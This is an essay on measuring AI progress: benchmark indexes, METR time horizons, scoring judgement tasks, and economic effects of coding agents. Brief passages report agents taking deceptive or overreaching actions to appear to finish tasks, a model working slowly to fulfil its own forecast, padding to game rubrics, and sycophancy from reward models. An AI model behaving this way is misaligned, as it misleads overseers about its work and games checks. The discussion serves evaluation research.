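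Epoch AI takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The second factor was only borderline significant, and it describes models from 2025 and earlier. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for individual industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on all tasks. But developers might buy such tasks even if the training carried over well, because practising a task directly could still be the fastest way to improve at it.

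The answer affects how much it costs to train one model to pass every benchmark. In a deep world, progress on some benchmarks brings progress on others without extra spending, whereas in a contingent world developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and the general factor lasts only as long as they keep doing so across all the benchmarks.

### Does training on one task help with others?

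A direct test of transfer would take two copies of the same model, train one on programming, say, and then compare both on chemistry, law and puzzles. Yang's earlier finding that models with long practice in mathematics were far less accurate in physics suggests that transfer is limited, even between neighbouring subjects.

Ho and colleagues offer broader but less direct evidence. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine for which a major developer had published a score with ten for which none had. If developers trained narrowly for the tests they publish, their models should appear more able on those tests than on the rest. The difference was 0.12 units on the original version of the index, which is less than three months of progress for the best models, since they gained about 0.55 units a year. It was not statistically significant.

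This is some evidence that published scores don't come mostly from narrow training. It doesn't show how far skills transfer, because a developer can train for a test without publishing a score on it, and many tests without published scores resemble tests that have them. For example, no major developer had reported a score on GSO-Bench, but its tasks involve making software faster, which is closely related to the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

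If skills carried over only between similar tasks, model rankings should match much more closely on benchmarks in the same subject than on benchmarks in different subjects. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics and coding, and 0.68 between them (its notes on method give these two figures the other way round). The gap is surprisingly small, but Epoch AI warns that differences in release date and training computation inflate the correlations, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

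As a better test, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, which shows skill on new questions but not how much of that skill came from training on physics rather than on something else.

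### The time horizon as a test case

The time horizon avoids the arbitrary units of the ECI by measuring ability in human working time. The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' horizons using their index alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that five more ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon.

METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour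 is barely harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a three-minute task has a difficulty of 10, a 30-minute task 11 and a five-hour task 20. A model with an ability of 10 has a 50% horizon of three minutes. One more point of ability increases the horizon tenfold, to 30 minutes, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes nine more points. The two increases look the same size on METR's graph.

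Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Both versions of their method predicted successes and failures better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave almost the same curves, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

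Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph may therefore measure models' ability on these tasks well, even where the minutes are misleading.

Their analysis also shows why the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so ten runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of ten tasks.

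The shortage of tasks also makes the horizon vulnerable to targeted training. The December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that that year's best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The task descriptions were public, and most tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy more training data of those kinds and raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at other tasks.

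According to the post, developers had commercial reasons to train for the skills METR's tasks test, so the tasks are a biased sample even if nobody trained for METR's graph itself. METR's recalculation without public tasks, described earlier, only partly addresses this bias. It can show whether a model benefited from seeing particular tasks, but practice on a public cybersecurity contest may also help with a private one.

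The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR researcher replied that quite different curves produced the same trend. The researcher thinks the trend is exponential because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. That answers the objection about the curve, but it also means the exponential shape depends on measuring ability in human time.

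Forecasts from the graph are less certain than the trend so far. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tried four statistical models that fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent language models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the graph ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

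A model's horizon on software tasks is also weak evidence of how it will do at other kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, for example, is no reason to expect it to do bookkeeping unaided that would take a person 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between how long video understanding tasks take people and how often models succeed at them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for mathematical programming puzzles and warned that they summarise performance on one benchmark and are not fixed properties of a model.

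METR has reported similar growth on benchmarks in several other fields. A critic of the graph, writing in Transformer, replies that these benchmarks share many of the same weaknesses and that developers train hard for all of them. If so, the similar results are weaker evidence of a general trend than they would be if the benchmarks were independent.

### Hitting the points without filling the space

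Exams work reasonably well for people because a person can rarely learn the tested skills without learning related ones. Someone who passes a bar exam has usually also learned to follow a client's story and to notice when a document is missing. The exam tests only a few abilities and leaves out skills like these because its designers can more or less take them for granted.

A model that developers have trained on thousands of exam-like tasks may do well on every test without having the skills between those tested, so nobody can assume that its high scores show general ability. Adding tests narrows the gaps, but only in areas where someone can write and score a test.

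The formula behind the ECI predicts that whoever has the higher ability will do better on every benchmark. In 2025, leading models beat most people on graduate-level science questions but lost to them on Chollet's newer puzzles, so no single number could have ranked those models and people together. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, so a model's position on it doesn't show how the model compares with people.

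On the other hand, models that score higher have usually been more useful. Ho and colleagues report that their rankings, which place GPT-5 above o3, for example, broadly match users' experience. This is an informal judgement, and users who have read launch announcements may expect the newer model to be better. But if benchmark scores measured only test-taking, people would often have found the older, lower-scoring model more useful, and they rarely have.

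This can be true even in a contingent world. If a developer has trained a model separately for mathematics, programming and customer service, a customer who needs all three gets a better model, whether or not the three skills come from one ability. We should expect different results in the two worlds mainly on tasks nobody has trained the model for.

Scores can also rank models correctly while exaggerating what they can do. Suppose the model in the earlier example replaced one that succeeded on 50% of checkable tasks and 30% of the others. The average test score rises from 48% to 86%, and success at work rises from 38% to 66%. The employer is right to switch to the new model, but should expect it to succeed on 66% of the work, not 86%.

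## Work that is hard to score: judgement, open aims and slow results

To correct a misleading benchmark average, an employer needs to know how often the model succeeds at hard-to-score work. Developers who want to use reinforcement learning to train a model for that work have a similar problem, because they need a score for every attempt.

Such work is hard to score partly because experts disagree about what a good result is. If their ratings differ only because of haste or mood, averaging helps. When each rating is typically off by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of four independent ratings will be off by about 0.1. But averaging can't resolve a disagreement about principles. If half the reviewers of a building plan want the cheapest safe design and the other half want the most beautiful one, the average reflects a standard that none of them holds.

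Business strategies and research directions also take years to produce results, and their circumstances never repeat. By the time a funder learns which research projects were worth the money, the model that chose them may be obsolete. Developers could train a new model on those decisions, but its training data may already include the projects' outcomes.

Sometimes people decide what they want only after the work has started. A couple asks an architect for four bedrooms, sees the drawings, and realises they would rather have three and a large kitchen. A grader that checked for four bedrooms would mark the better design wrong. Part of the architect's skill is helping clients find out what they want, and no one can write that down beforehand.

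### METR's November 2026 update

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's earlier time-horizon suite, like most benchmarks, used tasks that were well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added much longer tasks and some tasks that depend on judgement.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with about sevenfold at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every 131 days. The new figures fit METR's earlier ones fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring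 that to 40 hours a little over six months later, around the time OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

The week-long horizon is less certain than the doubling time, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

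The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR recruited stronger experts for harder tasks, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of such diagnostics.

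In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's employees found none of the designs useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

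Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than the standard METR applies to tests it would run. A design may have a sensible aim and a workable plan but add nothing to the tests METR already has. Faisal's description of the designs as not good enough for METR to use supports this reading. The task is therefore better evidence of a year's progress than of usefulness.

Neither news report mentions METR using the same scoring on evaluations designed by people. METR's staff would probably reject many proposals from human researchers too, so the result doesn't show how far the models are behind people.

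In the other judgement task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's test probably uses the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), because METR (2026) had used it to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but on a separate, open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR also found that, when progress was easy to verify, agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries.

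### Scoring an argument when nobody knows the answer

Cooper and colleagues study what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody can look up or test the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about free will may still agree that a particular objection misses the point.

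The dataset contains 951 critiques of short positions on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall. A model rates the same critiques and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts' ratings.

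One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, because it implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

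Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets out the formula for the model's error on a critique that the expert found reasonably clear:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevance + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's. Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from the main expert's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness, and matched on the rest. The weighted differences add up to an error of 0.73 (0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1), compared with the model's average error of 0.242 across the dataset.

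Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models put critiques of the same position in the right order, with larger penalties for confusing a very good critique with a very bad one. Random ratings had an average loss of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model they tested, had a loss of 0.080. Random ratings get half the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's loss means it got about 23% wrong, weighted by how far apart the expert's ratings were.

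The standard is mostly the judgement of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the critiques. The other five raters supplied 512 ratings in total, so at least 439 critiques were rated by only one person. The raters also discussed large disagreements and sometimes revised their ratings. Any people in METR's human comparison who took part in those discussions would have had an advantage over the models.

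### Four substitutes for an answer key

Developers can extend scoring to this kind of work in several ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Criteria written by an expert, and someone to apply them | A mark for each criterion and a weighted total |
| Model as grader | The question, the answer and usually a rubric | A score, or a choice between two answers |
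| Reward model | Many pairs of answers, with a record of which one people preferred | A number for any new answer |
| Forecast scored later | A probability for an event with a fixed date | A score once the outcome is known |

Experts using a rubric can agree on an overall rating even when they disagree about its parts. Four experts rated one critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They divided credit differently between strength and centrality, which is why the error formula multiplies the two.

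The time experts need to rate answers is a problem for training. Rating a short critique takes an expert about 5–15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a batch of 1,024 answers, as used in the training run described earlier, would take about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. Developers can reduce this time by having experts write the rubric once and a model apply it.

A model trained against a rubric may also learn to satisfy the criteria without doing good work. If a rubric for business plans gives a point for each risk the plan mentions, the model can list forty risks, most of them trivial. Cooper and colleagues' rating for irrelevant material guards against padding, but rubric writers have to think of each trick in advance. A rubric also can't reward the architect for discovering that the couple wanted a larger kitchen.

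**Model graders** are fast enough for training, but their mistakes matter more in training than in testing. Suppose a model writes 1,000 critiques, of which 100 are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It passes 90 good critiques and 90 bad ones, so half the critiques that training reinforces are bad, even though the grader is right 90% of the time. If bad critiques that pass are easier to write than good ones, their share will grow as training continues. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof.

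GPT-5's error rate of 23% may not apply to ordinary critiques, because Cooper and colleagues made the dataset harder by deliberately adding critiques that the best model graders disagreed about. On the other hand, long critiques that they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while critiques written by models were disproportionately weak. They suspect that a grader could do well just by recognising length and style. Training a model against such a grader would teach it to write long critiques in the researchers' style, whether or not the arguments were good.

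**Reward models** learn from people's choices between two answers. The usual formula gives each answer a number, here a and b, and converts the difference into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training sets the numbers to fit the recorded choices, and the reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

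Agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a reward model's quality. If 75% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, two people picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a reward model that always chooses the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 75% of the time. The model predicts people's choices better than they predict one another's, but it will also choose a flattering answer over a correct one whenever the majority does.

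Models trained on such scores can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Cooper and colleagues had worried that this might make newer models worse at judging arguments, but newer models generally did better, so any such effect was smaller than the other improvements. With enough training, a model may also find answers that score highly for reasons no rater would accept, such as sounding confident. To limit this, developers can collect new ratings as the model changes, or penalise it for moving too far from its starting point.

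**Forecasts** can be scored once the outcome is known, without relying on experts' opinions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who always says 80% averages 0.16, while one who always says 100% averages 0.20, so exaggerating makes the average score worse.

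The drawback is that luck takes a long time to average out. Suppose each of many events has a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this has an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. It takes about 370 independent forecasts for that advantage to exceed the usual margin of error. A company that makes one major strategic decision a year will never make that many. Developers can shorten the wait by asking a model about events that have already happened but came after its training data ends, provided that its search tools don't reveal the outcome.

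A model that can influence events may also learn to make its forecasts come true. An agent that predicts its own project will be late can get a good score by working slowly. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, so developers have reason to expect this kind of manipulation.

### Does checkable training improve judgement?

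Developers would need these imperfect graders much less if training on mathematics and programming also improved judgement. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each with one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning version was better at ordering critiques in six pairs, worse in three and equal in one. On average, it reduced loss by only about 0.001. They guess that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

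The comparison can't establish that by itself. In six of the pairs, both versions are the same model with long reasoning switched on or off. Switching it off doesn't undo the training, so these pairs can't show whether training improved the model's judgement. The other four pairs are separate models, and the reasoning version was better in three of them, with an average reduction of about 0.003. Each model's score has a margin of error of around 0.02, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

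The full ranking is mixed too. GPT-5 and o3-pro, both reasoning models, came first and second. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model without long reasoning, ranked above the reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Later evidence also suggests that transfer is limited. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Progress did not accelerate on the second version of WeirdML, where models work without external tools. Epoch AI says that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup, but that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A program can score WeirdML's tasks, so skills may fail to carry over even between two kinds of checkable work. In November, METR (2026) judged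 Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks.

Models' progress at designing evaluations is the best evidence that training on checkable tasks also improves judgement. In a year, while companies were training them heavily on such tasks, models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it. But companies also improved pretraining and may have trained models directly on research judgement, using rubrics or human ratings, so the cause of the improvement is unknown.

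A better experiment would train one copy of a model on mathematics and then compare it with the original on judgement tasks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used this design with Cooper and colleagues' critiques to measure the effect of a different kind of training. The model received the same prompt before and after that training. Outside researchers could run the mathematics experiment on small models, though the result might not hold for the largest ones.

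### Is the remainder shrinking, or is it what matters most?

Karpathy thinks that which tasks are automated first depends mainly on how easily the results can be verified. This implies that the work models can't be trained for will keep shrinking. The year's progress on evaluation design supports this. So does the dataset of critiques, which made it possible to at least score models on part of philosophy, a subject with almost no agreed answers.

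The opposing view is that the part that remains matters most, because it includes deciding what to do. Suppose a research team has a 20% chance of choosing a workable direction and, if it does, a 50% chance of carrying out the work correctly. Its chance of success is 10%. An AI that raises the second figure to 99% brings the total to 19.8%, and better execution alone can't raise it above 20%. Results outside benchmarks fit this view. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on METR's original suite.

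Judgement matters more when each attempt takes more time and money. If a team can try ten independent directions, each with a 20% chance of being workable, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one that is. Choosing well at the start therefore matters much more in clinical trials than in mathematics, where attempts take few resources.

Low-cost attempts are also useful only if there is a reliable way to check them, and evaluation design has none. METR's researchers would have to read every design themselves or trust another model to pick the best. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Models could therefore become good at some of this work well before anyone can measure how good they are.

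## From benchmark scores to economic effects

A benchmark task ends when the grader gives a score. At work, an employer first has to decide to use the model, and then someone has to check each result, redo it if it is wrong and fit it into the rest of the job. The time this takes varies, so two companies can use the same model on the same kind of task, with the same success rate, and save very different amounts of time.

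### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes a person three hours. An agent tries it first, and the person spends 30 minutes writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent has failed, the person does the whole task by hand. On average, the task then takes this much human time:

human time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, this comes to 30 + 0.77 × 180, or about 169 minutes, a saving of 11 minutes. At 46%, it comes to about 127 minutes, a saving of 53. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, so people may start using a model quite suddenly even if its scores have risen steadily.

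If checking took 90 minutes, using the agent that succeeds 46% of the time would waste time, because the average task would take 187 minutes. The same success rate can be valuable for software with thorough tests but worthless for a business plan that takes half a day to assess.

The formula also assumes that the person catches every failure. OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematical results on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics has unusually good tools for checking, and many of the proofs in the release had formal versions.

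### The part that stays slow

Most jobs include some steps that AI speeds up and others that it doesn't. If AI does a fraction f of the work k times faster, the whole job gets faster by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the total time falls to 28% of what it was (0.2 + 0.08), so the whole job is about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster.

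| Share of the job AI speeds up | AI part twice as fast | AI part ten times as fast | AI part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Better scores on tasks a model can already do mostly raise k. Once k is about ten, raising it further helps less than extending AI to more of the job.

In the 80% example, the steps done without AI grow from 20% of the working time to 71%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own staff, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will likewise take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

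Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made ideas easier to produce, but it had not made laboratory tests equally easy to run.

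Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same work, which they often don't. Some developers told METR (2026) that once they had agents, they took on different types of tasks that suited AI. METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much faster they did their tasks and how much more valuable their work was to them, their team or their leadership. A developer who builds ten internal tools in the time one used to take is ten times faster, but if colleagues use only two of them, the gain in value is much smaller.

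### From one job to a whole economy

Economists apply similar arithmetic to whole countries. In task-based growth models, they treat the economy as a list of tasks and estimate what share of them AI will take over or assist, and how much cheaper it will make those tasks.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He based the cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, so they don't include any savings that agents have made possible since.

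The result is very sensitive to those two numbers. If AI affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same arithmetic would give a gain of 20% over the decade, or about 1.8% a year.

The high forecasts assume that AI can eventually do almost everything. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that AI able to replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, but they did not think anyone should be confident that it would. Their argument depends on the economy reinvesting its extra output in more computers, which amounts to adding workers if computers can do the work of people.

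The low and high forecasts therefore differ mostly in f, the share of work that AI can do. Acemoglu's f is so small that even free labour on those tasks would add less than 5% to output. In the explosive forecasts, f is close to 100%, and the ceiling in Amdahl's law disappears.

AI research is a special case because faster research leads to better AI models, which could speed up research again. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a model of whether this feedback could sustain itself.

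### Tests made from paid work

One way to estimate f is to test models on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, the benchmark Clark discussed, does this for 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals then compared a model's output with an expert's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

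A month after GDPval came out, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as readily as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%.

The two benchmarks used models of about the same generation, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the grading standard. GDPval's tasks take a person about seven hours on average and come with a full description and all the necessary files. The freelance projects take several times longer and often require the agent to work with video, 3D models or many kinds of file at once. One flaw, such as a corrupted video, can make a whole project unacceptable.

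These early scores are much too old to describe the models of late 2026. The difference between the two benchmarks' scores is still a reason to be careful with any claim that AI can do a certain percentage of paid work, because the percentage depends heavily on which work the testers chose. Neither benchmark includes the conversation in which a client and a worker decide what the job is.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

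Data from real use avoid the problem of choosing test tasks, because employees choose the tasks. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish without human help the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
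|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. If researchers had delegated only the code at first and later switched 39% of their requests to monitoring, the average would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. No real research team would change its habits that abruptly, but a smaller shift could explain part of the increase.

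The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, and these tasks may also have become harder for their length.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left uncertain ones out of its graphs, which probably excluded a disproportionate amount of work that is hard to judge.

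By mid-August, agents were nevertheless running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. In October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. But an agent can run all night on an approach that doesn't work, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

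Some other changes are closer to useful output. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Fewer people came to the sessions where specialist teams help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions. But high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced, and in interviews researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

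OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Amdahl's law gives roughly the same speedup if AI does 44% of the work ten times faster. The question was hypothetical, and people used to a tool may overestimate how badly they would manage without it.

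This much use would be expensive for most employers. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is more than most companies pay anyone. At the 90th percentile, the cost was $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but another company would have to expect very valuable results before using agents this heavily.

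### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind is more cautious about its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

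Readers of headlines can easily miss the difference between writing code and finishing a change unaided. An agent could write 90% of the lines in every change and still need a person's help to finish each one. Automating the typing saves little time if people spend most of theirs understanding the problem and reviewing the result.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people spend on them, so the figure is a reasonable value for f, although Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

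If that 26% took no human time at all, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.

### Has AI research itself sped up?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to answer this. Its staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

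The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks growth in computing power does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this would mean AI had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

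Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot check that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

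The study is the best evidence that success on checkable tasks can speed up a whole line of work, because producing a better model takes planning, engineering, experiments and a lot of coordination. But in the study, a better model means one that scores higher on well-defined tasks. If AI mainly helps developers build training tasks that resemble benchmarks, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness for other work.

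A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer, but such experiments have become hard to run. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers had worked on the software for five years on average. They took about 20% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

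METR started a larger study that August and concluded that its data were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would underestimate the average gain. Lower pay probably discouraged others. METR also couldn't measure time properly when a developer ran several agents at once.

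METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

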